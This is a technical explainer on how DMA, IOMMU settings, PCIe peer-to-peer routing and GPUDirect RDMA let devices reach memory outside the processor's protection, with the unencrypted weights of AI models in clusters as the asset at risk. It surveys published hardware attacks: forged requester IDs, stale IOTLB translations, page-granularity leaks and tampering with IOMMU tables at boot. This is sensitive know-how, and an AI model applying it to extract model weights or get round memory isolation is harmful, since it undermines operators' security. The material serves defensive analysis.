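# DMA, the IOMMU and GPUDirect RDMA as paths around CPU memory protection in AI clusters

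## How does a device read memory without going through the processor?

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write a computer's memory without the processor executing a load or store for each piece of data. Storage drives, network cards and graphics processors (GPUs) rely on it. A 40-gigabit network card can move up to 60 million packets a second. Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues estimated in *Thunderclap* (2019) that this may take around 100 million separate memory operations in each direction. A processor that had to carry out each one would have little time for anything else.

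The circuit that keeps one program out of another's memory sits inside the processor and checks only the processor's own accesses, so it does not check devices that access memory directly. A separate unit, the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), can check those requests, but operators of AI clusters often configure it to check little because GPUs and network cards exchange data faster that way. These clusters hold the weights of AI models, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. While a model is in use, its weights usually sit unencrypted in memory that several devices can address.

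### What the processor checks

A program refers to its data by virtual addresses. The memory management unit (MMU), a circuit in the processor, converts each one to a physical address, the data's real location, before a load or store reaches memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, writes these conversions into page tables. Memory is divided into pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, and each table entry gives the physical page behind a virtual one and whether the program may read, write or execute it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* describes these tables as a tree of up to five levels. Going through the levels takes time, so the MMU keeps recent conversions in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB).

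Every process has its own top-level table, and the kernel switches tables whenever the processor switches to another process. A malicious program cannot reach a model's weights in another program's memory if no entry in its own tables leads to the pages that hold them. If a program tries to use an unmapped address or write to a read-only page, the processor stops the instruction and hands control to the kernel, which normally ends the program. The program cannot edit the tables either, because only the kernel can write to the pages that hold them.

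None of this applies to a device, because its requests do not start in the processor. Miller, Henderson and Jelinek's *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, the Linux kernel's manual for driver developers, illustrates the difference with a single buffer. The driver (the kernel code that operates the device) allocates the buffer at virtual address X, and the MMU maps X to physical address Y. The device cannot use X, because its requests never pass through the MMU. On a simple machine, the driver therefore gives the device Y. On a machine with an active IOMMU, the kernel picks another address, Z, and records in the IOMMU's tables that Z maps to Y, and the driver gives the device Z. In Intel's specification for VT-d, its version of the IOMMU, DMA requests likewise go through remapping hardware that is separate from the memory management hardware used for the processor's requests.

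A program's permissions do matter once, before the transfer starts. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), a manual for driver developers, sets out the usual order:

1. The program passes a virtual address and a length to a communication library.
2. A kernel driver has the kernel translate that range into a list of physical pages and hold them ready for the transfer (pinning).
3. The driver loads the list into the device's DMA engine, and the library starts the transfer.
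4. Some time after the transfer, the library releases the pages.

The check therefore happens in software, at set-up, and the device then works from a list. Unaltered firmware, the software built into the device, keeps to the list, but nothing in the sequence forces altered firmware to do so. Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues (2025) note in *Thunderhammer* that a malicious or compromised device may be able to reach all of physical memory, even where the driver meant to share only certain regions. They worked with a commercially available board that reads and modifies any system memory by physical address when the machine's IOMMU is switched off.

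### A memory request on PCIe

Inside a server, most such devices connect through PCI Express (PCIe), a set of point-to-point links arranged as a tree. The root complex, the hardware at the top of the tree, joins the devices to the processor and memory. Switches branch out below it, and the devices sit at the ends. A memory request is a packet with a header of 12 or 16 bytes. The header gives the type of request (read or write), an address of 32 or 64 bits, the amount of data and the sender's requester ID. This ID is a 16-bit number that combines a bus number, a device number and a function number, which is included because one card may present several functions.

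To read a buffer in host memory, the main memory attached to the server's processor, a network card sends a request packet containing the buffer's address. Under the routing rules in *PCI Express System Architecture* (2003), a switch that receives the packet compares the address first with the switch's own ranges, then with the ranges behind each of its downstream ports. If nothing matches, the switch forwards the packet upward. At the root complex, the IOMMU, if enabled, uses the requester ID to select a translation table, then either translates the address or rejects the request. The data returns in a second packet, called a completion, which the switches route by requester ID rather than address. If the IOMMU rejected the request, the completion carries an error code. A write request carries its data with it, and the sender receives no completion, whether or not the write took effect.

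The header identifies a device but not the program or user that the device is working for, although an optional prefix can add a number for an address space. The switches compare addresses to find a route, and this comparison does not check whether the sender should have the data.

The important case for GPU clusters is a request whose address falls in the range behind another port of the same switch, because the switch can send the packet directly to that port. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support*, this peer-to-peer traffic can stay within the switches and never reach the root port, depending on a group of switch settings called Access Control Services (ACS). The IOMMU sits at the root complex, so it can't check traffic that stays within the switches.

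### GPU memory as a range of addresses

A device needs its own addresses to receive requests, and it gets them through base address registers (BARs). Each BAR defines a window of physical addresses through which the device exposes its registers or memory. A device has at most six BARs, each 32 bits wide, and a window with a 64-bit address uses two of them.

*PCI Express System Architecture* describes how system software sets up a 1-megabyte window. The software writes a one to every bit of the base address register (BAR) and reads the result back. The lowest four bits describe the type of window. The designer has fixed some of the bits above them at zero, and the lowest bit above them that reads back as one gives the size. Here it is bit 20, so the window spans 2^20 bytes. The software then writes a start address, in this case 2 gigabytes, into the upper bits. Once the software switches on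 address decoding, the device responds to every memory request for an address in that window.

A GPU uses one such window for its own memory. AMD's *Troubleshoot BAR access limitation* (2026) lists three main windows for its GPUs: one of 8 or 16 gigabytes for GPU memory, a "doorbell" window that software uses to signal new work, and a window for control registers. AMD writes that the memory window generally matches the size of the GPU's memory, but it can be smaller. In AMD's example of an older card, it spans only 256 megabytes.

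Anything in the window is addressed like ordinary memory. The processor can load from it, and according to NVIDIA, a PCIe device reads and writes a peer's window just as it does system memory, though NVIDIA's driver must first pin the GPU pages. The limits AMD describes on this access are by-products of hardware design. For example, a device that can form only 44-bit addresses cannot reach a window that starts above that range. An operator can remove this obstacle by moving the window lower, as AMD advises for making peer-to-peer transfers work.

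### Memory access over a network

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) extends DMA to other machines by letting a network card read or write another computer's memory without that computer's processor handling the data. AI clusters commonly run RDMA over InfiniBand, a separate network technology with its own adapters and switches, or over Ethernet, using RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet).

*SafarDB* (2026), a paper on distributed databases, breaks an RDMA read into steps. A program on the requesting machine places a work entry in a queue and writes to its network card's doorbell register. The card fetches the entry, verifies permissions and sends the request. The receiving card unpacks the request, verifies permissions again, reads the data over PCIe from the address in the request, and sends it back. *OpenRDMA* (2026), a design in which GPUs issue the network requests, describes a similar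 sequence, in which the card translates the address, checks that the memory's registration and keys are still valid, and then issues a PCIe read. That PCIe request looks like any other from the network card, so only the card's own checks take account of the remote machine.

The memory a device reads can be on a GPU. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* documents a kernel module that lets InfiniBand adapters read and write GPU memory directly, over InfiniBand or RoCE, without copying the data through host memory.

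### Where the weights lie

A model's weights typically start as files on a storage server or on a local NVMe drive, a flash drive that connects over PCIe. Many operators encrypt these files, but a GPU cannot compute with encrypted weights, so they must be decrypted when the model is loaded. The drive or the network card writes the file into a buffer in host memory by DMA. If the file was encrypted, either the drive decrypts it before sending it or software decrypts it in host memory. The GPU's DMA engine then copies the weights into GPU memory over PCIe or, on some machines, over a faster link between processor and GPU. Operating systems keep recently read file data in spare memory, so plaintext weights can remain in host memory well after the GPU has its own copy.

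Model weights can also move from storage to a GPU without a host buffer, since NVIDIA's manual lists storage adapters among the devices that can exchange data directly with a GPU. A network card may then send the weights from GPU memory to other machines, for example when a new server loads its model from a running one, or when a training cluster sends updated weights to the machines that run the model.

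| Place | State of the weights | What can address them there |
|---|---|---|
| Storage drive | Encrypted, if the operator encrypts stored files | The drive's controller, and the host by way of it |
| Buffer or file cache in host memory | Plaintext after decryption | The kernel, programs with a mapping, and any device whose requests can reach those pages |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | The GPU, plus the processor and other PCIe devices through the GPU's BAR |
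| Network between nodes | Plaintext, unless the operator encrypts the traffic | No memory access, but equipment on the route carries the data |
| Host or GPU memory of another node | Plaintext | That node's own devices, including its network card when it serves remote requests |

This describes ordinary servers. Confidential computing, which encrypts memory and restricts what the host itself can read, changes several of the entries.

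NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* lists twelve devices capable of DMA in one current node, a GB300 system. They are arranged in four groups, each with a GPU, a ConnectX-8 network card and an NVMe drive. Each network card also appears on PCIe a second time, as a separate function for direct transfers. In the first group, the card's ordinary function has the address 0000:03:00.0, while its second function (0009:03:00.0) is in the same PCIe domain as the GPU (0009:06:00.0). To limit that card's access to memory, an operator has to account for both functions.

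### Three starting points for an attacker

A hostile device is the oldest threat of this kind. FireWire gave external peripherals DMA, and in the 2000s attackers used it to read a computer's physical memory and extract passwords and disk encryption keys. Similar attacks followed over PCIe and Thunderbolt, a connector that carries PCIe outside the case. In 2012 Apple's macOS 10.8.2 became the first system to enable the IOMMU by default against malicious peripherals, which blocked many of these attacks. In a data centre, a device that is already installed is more of a worry than one an outsider plugs in. Markettos and colleagues' threat model includes a PCIe network card whose firmware someone altered in the factory, in the supply chain or through a bad update. Such a card can send any PCIe request its hardware can form, without needing an account on the machine or running code on its processor.

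Software with root, the administrator's full control over an operating system, can already read most host memory with ordinary processor instructions. If plaintext weights sit on an unprotected host, DMA adds little beyond a fast way to move them out. The device paths matter more when memory is meant to be protected even from root, as in a confidential virtual machine. Root can also reprogram devices and loosen the IOMMU's settings, which may make an attack by someone else easier.

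A remote machine on the same InfiniBand or RoCE network has the least access. It controls neither the host nor any device in it, and can only send packets to the host's network card. But if a request passes the card's checks, the card performs the memory access for the remote machine, using the card's own requester ID. An IOMMU that allows the card to reach a page cannot distinguish a request prompted by a local program from one prompted by a remote machine.

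## What does an IOMMU check, and what do its settings leave open?

The operating system writes the IOMMU's translation tables and chooses how strictly the IOMMU applies them. In the loosest setting, a network card can read all of a server's memory even though the IOMMU is on.

### One request through the tables

The address that the kernel picks for a device's buffer is called an I/O virtual address (IOVA). Before the transfer, the kernel writes an entry for it in the device's I/O page tables. Rothwell (2019), in *Exploitation from malicious PCI Express peripherals*, a doctoral thesis, describes what an Intel IOMMU does when the device then sends its request:

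1. The IOMMU takes the 16-bit requester ID from the packet. The upper 8 bits, the bus number, select one of 256 entries in a root table. That entry points to a context table for the bus.
2. The lower 8 bits, the device and function numbers, select one of 256 entries in the context table. This entry holds the number of the device's domain and a pointer to the domain's I/O page tables.
3. The IOMMU splits a 48-bit IOVA into four 9-bit indexes and a 12-bit offset. Each index selects an entry at one level of the page tables, and the last entry gives a physical page.
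4. The IOMMU compares the request with the read and write permissions for that page.
5. If the permissions allow the request, the IOMMU joins the offset to the physical page number and passes the request on to memory.

Suppose a network card at bus 3, device 0, function 0 asks to read IOVA ff528000 (in hexadecimal). The IOMMU looks up root entry 3 and then context entry 0. It splits the address into the page-table indexes 0, 3, 506 and 296, with an offset of 0. If the last page-table entry gives physical page e670, the IOMMU reads from physical address e670000.

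A domain is a set of mappings that one or more devices use. Two devices in the same domain can reach the same memory. Linux usually gives each device its own domain, so the network card can't reach a buffer that the kernel maps for a storage drive.

The full lookup takes six memory reads, two to identify the device's tables and four to translate the address. To avoid repeating them, the IOMMU keeps recent translations and their permissions in a cache, the I/O translation lookaside buffer (IOTLB). It tags each entry with the requester ID so that one device cannot use another's translation. AMD's IOMMU works almost the same way, but it replaces the root and context tables with a single table of up to 2 megabytes, indexed by the whole requester ID. Arm's SMMU does the same job with tables that are laid out differently.

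If an entry is missing or does not permit the request, the IOMMU blocks it, records the fault and interrupts the processor so that the kernel can log the fault. The kernel has to map a buffer before the transfer begins because a device cannot restart a blocked DMA request, as Intel noted in its 2006 specification for VT-d. A processor, by contrast, can repeat an instruction after the kernel supplies a missing page.

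The lookup depends on the requester ID being correct, and the device itself writes that ID into the packet. Rothwell recounts a 2014 experiment in which Sang and colleagues built a board that sent requests under other devices' IDs. The IOMMU accepted the board's writes as if they came from the device it was imitating. Reads were less useful to the attacker because the switches sent the data to the device that really had that ID. Source validation, an ACS setting on PCIe ports, stops this spoofing by rejecting any packet whose ID does not belong to a device behind that port.

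### IOMMU groups

The IOMMU cannot always isolate two devices from each other, whatever its tables contain. Linux puts such devices in the same IOMMU group, which is the smallest set of devices that the hardware can isolate from the rest of the machine. The kernel sets the translation mode for the whole group. An operator who gives one device in a group to a virtual machine has to keep the host and other virtual machines from using the rest.

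Devices can be in one group because their requests carry the same ID. PCI, the predecessor of PCIe, had no requester IDs, so a bridge from PCI to PCIe sends every request under the bridge's own ID. Rothwell reports that in 2010 Sang and colleagues put a FireWire card and a network card behind one such bridge. The IOMMU could not tell the two cards apart, and a modified iPod on the FireWire port used the network card's buffers to inject forged network messages into the host.

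In GPU servers, devices usually share an IOMMU group because of peer-to-peer traffic. Linux groups a network card and a GPU together if the ACS settings let a switch pass packets directly between them. The IOMMU can isolate devices in separate groups, but its mode determines whether it does.

### What a device can reach in each Linux mode

Linux can leave the IOMMU off, run it in pass-through mode, or translate addresses with either delayed or strict invalidation. Invalidation removes an old translation from the IOTLB. An operator sets the mode for the machine with a boot option, and newer kernels also show a type for each group under `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups`.

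| Mode | Boot option | Group type | What a device can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | `intel_iommu=off` or `amd_iommu=off` | None | Every physical address that it can form, including host memory and other devices' BARs |
| Pass-through | `iommu=pt` | `identity` | The same addresses as with the IOMMU off |
| Delayed invalidation ("lazy") | `iommu.strict=0` | `DMA-FQ` | Pages currently mapped for it, plus recently unmapped pages whose translations are still in the IOTLB |
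| Strict invalidation | `iommu.strict=1` | `DMA` | Pages currently mapped for it |

In every mode, these limits leave out peer-to-peer traffic that stays within a switch.

Pass-through mode differs from "off" in how the machine handles interrupts. A PCIe device raises an interrupt by writing to a special address, and the IOMMU can check these writes separately from ordinary DMA (interrupt remapping). AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* describes pass-through as leaving this check on and switching address translation off, so the whole platform shares one address space for system memory and device windows. The check helps guard against forged interrupts, which researchers used in 2011 to attack Xen, a program that runs virtual machines, but it does not protect weights. A network card in pass-through mode can read any plaintext weights in host memory, including copies left in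 the file cache.

The pass-through setting, `iommu=pt`, applies only to devices that the host itself uses. If the host gives a network card to a virtual machine, Linux still places the card in a translated domain that contains only that machine's memory. A server can therefore protect its tenants from each other's devices while its own devices can access all of its memory. Cluster operators often choose pass-through because it is faster and makes transfers between devices easier.

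In the two translating modes, the IOMMU restricts a device only as tightly as its driver requests. If a driver maps a 100-gigabyte region of weights for a network card and leaves it mapped for the whole run, the card can read the region at any time, even when the driver hasn't ordered a transfer, because the IOMMU has no record of those orders.

By default, Linux uses delayed invalidation, or lazy mode, on Intel and AMD machines and strict invalidation on most others. Lei, a kernel developer at Huawei, proposed adding lazy mode for Arm processors and described it as giving "increased throughput at the cost of reduced device isolation". Xia and Xie, in *iommu: set the default iommu-dma mode as non-strict*, later proposed making lazy mode the Arm default for openEuler, a Linux distribution. On a 25-gigabit network card, they measured 18 to 20 gigabits a second in strict mode and 23.5 in lazy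 mode.

These settings are easy to misread. Rothwell found that `iommu=on` did not start Intel's IOMMU, which needed `intel_iommu=on` unless the distributor had built the kernel to start it. Older guides recommend `intel_iommu=strict` or `amd_iommu=fullflush`. *iommu: Enhance IOMMU default DMA mode build options*, a set of kernel patches, made both of these other names for `iommu.strict=1`. When Brucker reviewed the patch that added the `DMA-FQ` type, he asked for the type's description to include the trade-off between security and performance, because a normal user was more likely to look there than in the documentation for boot options.

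### The rest of the page

Even in strict mode, a device can access memory outside its buffer, because the IOMMU grants access in whole pages, normally of 4,096 bytes, and does not check the 12-bit offset within the page.

Suppose a driver maps a 2-kilobyte buffer at the start of a 4-kilobyte page. The page-table entry covers the whole page, so the device can also read the other 2 kilobytes, or overwrite them if the entry allows writing. A 1,500-byte buffer, enough for the contents of a standard Ethernet packet, exposes 2,596 extra bytes. If a 2-kilobyte buffer crosses a page boundary, the kernel has to map both pages, which exposes 6,144 extra bytes. In general, a buffer of *b* bytes that touches *n* pages exposes 4,096*n* − *b* extra bytes.

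IOMMUs can also map large pages of 2 megabytes or 1 gigabyte, which could make the problem much worse. Linux avoids this by using a large page only where the mapping fills it. In Rothwell's example, Linux maps a suitably aligned region of 2,052 kilobytes as one 2-megabyte page and one 4-kilobyte page. It maps a region of 2,044 kilobytes as 511 pages of 4 kilobytes each.

The extra bytes may belong to the kernel or to another device. For instance, if a storage drive's buffer and a network card's buffer share a page, the network card can read whatever the drive delivers. Strict invalidation does not prevent this, because the network card's mapping is valid.

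This gap probably exposes little of the model weights directly. A weight buffer of several gigabytes fills nearly all of its pages, so a device with access to a neighbouring buffer could see only a fragment at either end. Exposing kernel data beside a small network buffer is the greater danger. Markettos and colleagues' Thunderclap attacks used such data to take control of the host, and an attacker who controls the host can read the weights by ordinary means.

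### Bounce buffers

Linux can close the page-size gap with a temporary buffer, called a bounce buffer. The kernel allocates the buffer in pages that hold no unrelated data and maps only those pages for the device. The processor copies data into the buffer before the device reads it, and copies data out after the device writes it.

Linux first used bounce buffers for devices that could form only 32-bit addresses and so could not reach memory above 4 gigabytes, according to the kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb*. The kernel gave these devices a buffer in low memory and copied the data from there. The same code now isolates buffers for devices that the kernel considers untrusted.

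The copying takes processor time, which DMA was meant to save. By default, the kernel also sets aside only 64 megabytes for bounce buffers, and each buffer can hold at most 256 kilobytes, so moving 1 gigabyte of weights would take at least 4,096 of them. For these reasons, the kernel uses bounce buffers only where it has to.

The patches for untrusted devices followed the publication of Thunderclap in 2019. Lu's *Bounce page for untrusted devices* (2019) treats external devices differently because the system cannot trust them as much as built-in ones. On this view, a built-in device will generally stay within its buffer, while one plugged into a Thunderbolt port may not. The code at first worked only with Intel's IOMMU. In *iommu: Allow the dma-iommu api to use bounce buffers*, Murphy and Lu (2020) copied it into the layer that different IOMMU drivers share.

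The conference talk *Prevent DMA attacks from untrusted devices* (Lu, 2019) lists the other measures Linux takes when a machine has an untrusted device: it forces the IOMMU on, applies strict invalidation to that device, and disables ATS, which lets a device translate addresses itself. Together these measures address much of what a hostile device could otherwise do.

These protections seldom apply in a data centre, though. Linux typically marks a device as untrusted because it is connected through an external port, so a network card in an internal slot is not normally marked, even if an attacker has replaced its firmware. An operator who wants this protection for internal cards has to arrange it separately and accept the copying, which would be hard to do at the speed of a GPU cluster's network.

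### Translations that outlive their buffers

When a driver has finished with a buffer, the kernel deletes the buffer's entry from the I/O page tables. The IOMMU's cache, the IOTLB, may still hold the old translation, and the IOMMU does not read the tables when it finds a translation in the cache. The device can keep using the page until the kernel invalidates the cached entry.

In strict mode the kernel invalidates the cached entry at every unmap and waits for the IOMMU to finish. *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability* (Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues, 2024) measured this wait at an average of 2,548 processor cycles on an Intel Xeon and 6,968 on an AMD EPYC. A busy network driver may map and unmap buffers millions of times a second. A 200-gigabit link between two Intel servers carried 140 gigabits a second in strict mode and 198 with delayed invalidation, almost the same as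 with no IOMMU.

Delayed invalidation saves this time by batching requests. Linux collects them in a queue for each processor core, then clears all of a domain's cached translations when a queue passes 256 requests or after 10 milliseconds, whichever comes first. If each request covers one 4-kilobyte page, a full queue leaves about 1 megabyte of memory exposed.

A hostile device can exploit this window in two ways. It can change data after the kernel has checked it, for example by rewriting a network packet that has just passed the firewall. It can also wait for the kernel to reuse the page and then read the new contents, which is the greater concern for model weights.

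Rajapaksha and colleagues demonstrated this kind of read in QEMU, a program that emulates a complete computer. Their emulated machine ran Linux 6.4 with delayed invalidation and had a storage drive and an Intel network card. They filled the drive with a recognisable value and modified the emulated card so that it would reread addresses it had recently used. Then they ran network traffic and random disk reads at the same time. In one case that they traced, the sequence was as follows:

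1. The driver mapped a page for the network card, and the card read it legitimately.
2. The driver unmapped and freed the page, but the card's translation stayed in the IOTLB.
3. The kernel gave the same page to the storage drive, which wrote data from the disk into it.
4. The network card used the old translation to read the drive's data.

The card repeatedly read the drive's data. The team traced some of these leaks to delayed invalidation and others to buffers that shared a page.

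The experiment confirms that Linux reuses pages quickly enough for the attack to work, but it does not give a rate for real hardware. QEMU's IOTLB holds 1,024 entries, whereas a real one may hold as few as 32, so an old translation could disappear sooner. A device could keep the translation in the cache by using it often enough. The attacker also cannot choose which data will land in a freed page. Rothwell's thesis had identified the same weakness, but Rothwell did not use it because other flaws seemed likely to give more reliable attacks.

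A server that loads weights from disk into recently freed pages could leak pieces of a model this way. Collecting a whole model would take many such reads, and the attacker would have to put the pieces in order. Long-lived RDMA buffers create fewer of these opportunities because the driver rarely unmaps them, but the card can read them directly for as long as they stay mapped.

The team also proposed a hardware change that would add one bit to each IOTLB entry to show whether the entry was still usable. When the kernel unmapped a page, it would write the IOVA and the requester ID to a new register, and the IOMMU would find the matching entry and clear its bit. Any later request that hit the entry would fail. The kernel could still remove old entries in batches, since devices could no longer use them.

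In the emulated machine, this design carried 3.95 gigabits a second, compared with 3.51 in strict mode and 4.73 with delayed invalidation. It stopped every leak caused by old translations in five test runs. Leaks from shared pages continued until the team added bounce buffers.

The speed advantage is harder to judge. Only a chip maker could build the change into a real IOMMU, and the emulator may not reproduce the delay from the extra lookup. All processor cores would also have to take turns writing to the new register. This caused little trouble at 4 gigabits a second, but it might cause more at 200.

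Software can also avoid invalidation. Rajapaksha and colleagues describe a 2016 design by Markuze and colleagues in which devices use only a fixed set of permanently mapped buffers, and the processor copies all data in and out. The kernel never unmaps these buffers, so it leaves no outdated translations behind. The buffers' pages hold nothing else, so devices can't reach unrelated data on the same page. A 2018 successor copied only the parts of a packet that the kernel needs to examine, such as the header. It was nearly as fast as delayed invalidation, but it works only for network traffic.

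### Before the IOMMU starts

All of these modes depend on tables that the kernel writes during start-up, but a hostile device may be active before then. The firmware scans the PCIe devices early on, which gives each one its ID. On many machines it also lets them use DMA from that point, long before the operating system loads.

The Linux kernel later writes the IOMMU's tables into main memory, stores their address in a register and switches translation on. Until translation is on, a device can alter the tables unless something else blocks DMA. Rothwell describes a 2016 demonstration in which a programmable PCIe board repeatedly wrote a table entry during startup that gave it access to all physical memory. Linux then turned the IOMMU on with this entry in place, so the board had full access while the IOMMU appeared to be working normally.

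The attacker had to know where the tables would be. On the test machine, their location stayed the same across boots as long as the hardware, firmware and kernel did not change. An attacker could therefore learn it from an identical machine, and a large cluster may contain thousands of those. Randomising the kernel's memory layout makes the location harder to predict, but blocking early DMA prevents this attack.

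The firmware is responsible for blocking DMA until the operating system takes over, which it can do by switching on the IOMMU before devices can send requests. Intel's 2006 specification already included registers that close chosen ranges of memory to DMA. A revision in November 2017 added a flag that firmware can set to indicate to the operating system that it has restricted DMA at the handover, according to the revision history in Intel's current specification. In April 2021 Intel added Abort DMA Mode, in which the IOMMU rejects DMA requests without needing translation tables.

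The 2017 flag still allows DMA to certain memory regions that the firmware reserves for devices. The firmware also sets the flag itself, so the protection depends on the firmware having done its work correctly. Linux also has an option, `efi=disable_early_pci_dma`, which turns off DMA at the PCIe bridges before the kernel takes control. It can cause problems on some hardware, and *How to properly enable IOMMU on Linux?*, a user's guide on the Privacy Guides forum, recommends it only with a warning.

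### Virtual machines and hostile devices

Rothwell argued that these gaps reflect the original purpose of IOMMUs, which was to let virtual machines use real hardware directly. Security researchers commonly believe that IOMMUs were designed to resist malicious devices, but Rothwell concluded that this was not the designers' aim.

In tests for Rothwell's 2017 thesis, two versions of Ubuntu, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1 and FreeBSD 10.3 all left the IOMMU off by default. Windows 10 Enterprise could use it, but only to protect a small security kernel, which left the main operating system's memory open to devices. macOS turned it on but gave every device the same mappings. Earlier IOMMUs also had other uses, such as making scattered memory pages appear to a graphics card as one continuous block.

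Intel's 2006 specification lists uses for the IOMMU beyond virtual machines. An ordinary operating system could, for example, use it to shield critical code and data from all devices or to give each device a separate domain. But the specification describes the danger as "erroneous or unintended corruption" caused by drivers that program their devices incorrectly, which is a concern about faults rather than attacks.

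Even with virtual machines, the main concern was hostile software using a trustworthy device. For example, a tenant might instruct a network card to read another tenant's memory, and the IOMMU would block the request. Much of the IOMMU's weakness against hostile devices comes from behaviour that this threat model left out, such as forging a device ID, searching the rest of a page for secrets or attacking the IOMMU's tables during start-up.

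Vendors have since added protections that are useful mainly against hostile devices, including Intel's firmware flag and Abort DMA Mode. In October 2020, Intel began recommending that software enable ACS on root ports. Linux introduced its special treatment of untrusted devices in 2019, and AMD now lists preventing unauthorised DMA among the IOMMU's functions. Rothwell's claim fairly describes the early priorities but no longer describes what the hardware can do, and it understates Intel's early interest in protecting operating systems.

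Data-centre settings have changed less. The same AMD page recommends pass-through mode for servers with its Instinct accelerators, the GPUs it sells for AI work. On a server set up this way, the IOMMU does not restrict which memory pages the host's network cards can read.

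## How does GPUDirect RDMA put GPU memory on the network?

Without GPUDirect RDMA, a program that sends data from a GPU to another machine first copies the data into host memory, and the network card reads it from there. NVIDIA removed this copy with GPUDirect RDMA, introduced with its Kepler GPUs and version 5.0 of CUDA, its GPU programming platform. The network card now reads and writes GPU memory directly, through the GPU's BAR. Before the transfers start, kernel drivers select which parts of GPU memory to expose.

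### From a pointer to a transfer

A CUDA program has a single range of virtual addresses for host and GPU memory, and the CUDA library can determine from an address which of the two holds the data. If the program's CPU code tries to load from a GPU address, the MMU finds no physical page mapped to that address and the processor stops the instruction. The network card can still read the same data because the drivers give it a different address inside the GPU's BAR.

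NVIDIA presents the set-up as a variation on an ordinary DMA transfer:

| Step | Buffer in host memory | Buffer in GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The program passes a virtual address and a length to a communication library | The same, but the library also asks CUDA whether the address belongs to a GPU |
| Pinning | The kernel finds the physical pages and holds them in place | NVIDIA's driver finds the GPU pages, holds them in place and maps them into the BAR |
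| Address list | The network card gets addresses in host memory | The network card gets addresses in the GPU's BAR |
| Transfer | The card sends PCIe requests to host memory | The card sends PCIe requests to the GPU |
| Release | The kernel unpins the pages | NVIDIA's driver unpins the pages |

NVIDIA wrote its own pinning functions because operating systems had no adequate way for one driver to pass a range of device addresses to another.

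Before a program can send a block of weights from a server's GPU to another machine, the network card's driver gives NVIDIA's driver the block's virtual address and length, and gets back a list of addresses in the BAR, one for each page. The card's driver loads this list into the card. The program can then start any number of transfers by writing to the card's registers, without calling the kernel. For each transfer, the card sends read requests to the BAR, the GPU returns the data, and the card puts it on the network.

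The CPU does nothing more once the program has started the transfer. It may not even be needed to start it, because NVIDIA's PeerDirect Async feature lets a GPU control the network card directly. Programs running on the GPU are not notified of the traffic either, and one that is running when a network write arrives may read old data or a mixture of old and new.

Transfers are fastest when only PCIe switches lie between the GPU and the network card. A route through one processor works but is slower, especially for reads, and a route between two processors may be very slow or unreliable. Designers of GPU servers therefore have good reason to put the card and the GPU under one switch, where their traffic may never reach the IOMMU. According to NVIDIA's manual, the IOMMU must also be off or in pass-through mode.

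### The BAR1 window

NVIDIA's tools report the window for GPU memory as BAR1. Pinning a buffer takes up space in this window, which the driver typically maps in 64-kilobyte chunks. Unpinned memory normally has no address in the window.

The smallest BAR1 on Kepler GPUs was 256 megabytes, and the driver reserved 32 of those. The remaining 224 megabytes held 3,584 chunks, so other devices could reach only a small part of a model at a time. On some of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs the window is 16 gigabytes or larger, which holds at least 262,144 chunks. A larger window lets software pin far more of a model at once and leave it pinned.

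The network driver has to round each buffer outward to 64-kilobyte boundaries before pinning it. For example, a 100-kilobyte buffer that starts 40 kilobytes into a chunk touches three chunks, so the driver exposes 192 kilobytes, including 92 that the program did not ask to share. The IOMMU's 4-kilobyte pages cause the same problem, but these chunks are 16 times as large. In most cases the extra data probably belongs to the same program, because the GPU's own pages are at least this large on the GPUs that NVIDIA describes. It could still include weights stored next to a small communication buffer.

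NVIDIA's manual describes no check on which device uses a mapping. So if a driver pins weights for one network card, a second card or a storage drive could also read them, as long as the switches and the IOMMU let its requests through.

### Memory that stays pinned

Pinning GPU memory can take milliseconds. A 400-gigabit network card can send 50 megabytes in one millisecond, so pinning a small buffer could take far longer than sending it. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to use lazy unpinning, which means leaving memory pinned after a transfer in case the program uses the same buffer again.

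Communication libraries usually manage pinning with a registration cache, a list of the buffers they have already pinned. When a program sends from a listed buffer, the library reuses the old mapping. In NVIDIA's example, the library unpins the least recently used buffer only when the total pinned memory passes a set limit or the BAR runs out of space. With a large BAR and a high limit, a buffer could stay pinned until the program frees it or exits.

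Even explicitly unpinning a buffer may leave part of it mapped in the BAR. Since CUDA 7.0, overlapping buffers can share BAR space, and the driver keeps the shared part mapped while another buffer still needs it.

How much of a model this exposes depends on what the software pins. A library may copy outgoing data through small staging buffers and pin only those, so the network card can't address most of the weights. But if a server pins the weights themselves so that other machines can load the model from it, the card can address that entire copy while it stays pinned.

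The cache can also cause errors without an attacker. A program may free a buffer and later get the same virtual address for different memory, perhaps on another GPU. If the library still uses the old mapping, it sends the wrong data. NVIDIA gives developers two ways to avoid this. The library can intercept every CUDA call that allocates or frees memory, or it can get the buffer's ID from CUDA, a unique number that changes when a program reallocates the memory. The second method adds a CUDA call each time the library uses a buffer, so NVIDIA recommends interception where delay matters. Both methods run in the program's own process to prevent accidental errors, so neither restricts the card.

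### Who may map a buffer

NVIDIA's driver has had two rules for deciding whether to pin GPU memory for another device. The older one uses a pair of numbers called tokens, which together identify a GPU address space. CUDA gives the tokens to the program, which passes them to the network driver with the buffer's address. Anyone with the right tokens can map the memory, and NVIDIA writes that its driver makes no additional checks. One token is a random 64-bit number, so an attacker could not realistically guess it, but a leaked token would let them map the memory.

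Since CUDA 6.0, a network driver can supply zeros instead of the tokens, and NVIDIA's driver then accepts the request only from the process that owns the memory. This is safer because there is no secret token to leak. NVIDIA has deprecated the tokens but still supports them.

Both rules protect one program from another, but they apply to requests made through NVIDIA's driver. A device that already holds an address in the BAR does not go through that driver, so it needs neither a token nor the owner's process.

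### Taking access back

A program may free GPU memory, or crash, while a network card still has its address. To handle this, the network driver must supply a callback when it pins the memory, a function that NVIDIA's driver can call to withdraw access. The sequence is as follows:

1. The program frees the memory or exits.
2. NVIDIA's driver calls the network driver's function and waits for it to return.
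3. The network driver waits for unfinished transfers, then removes its references to the pages.
4. NVIDIA's driver removes the mapping from the BAR.

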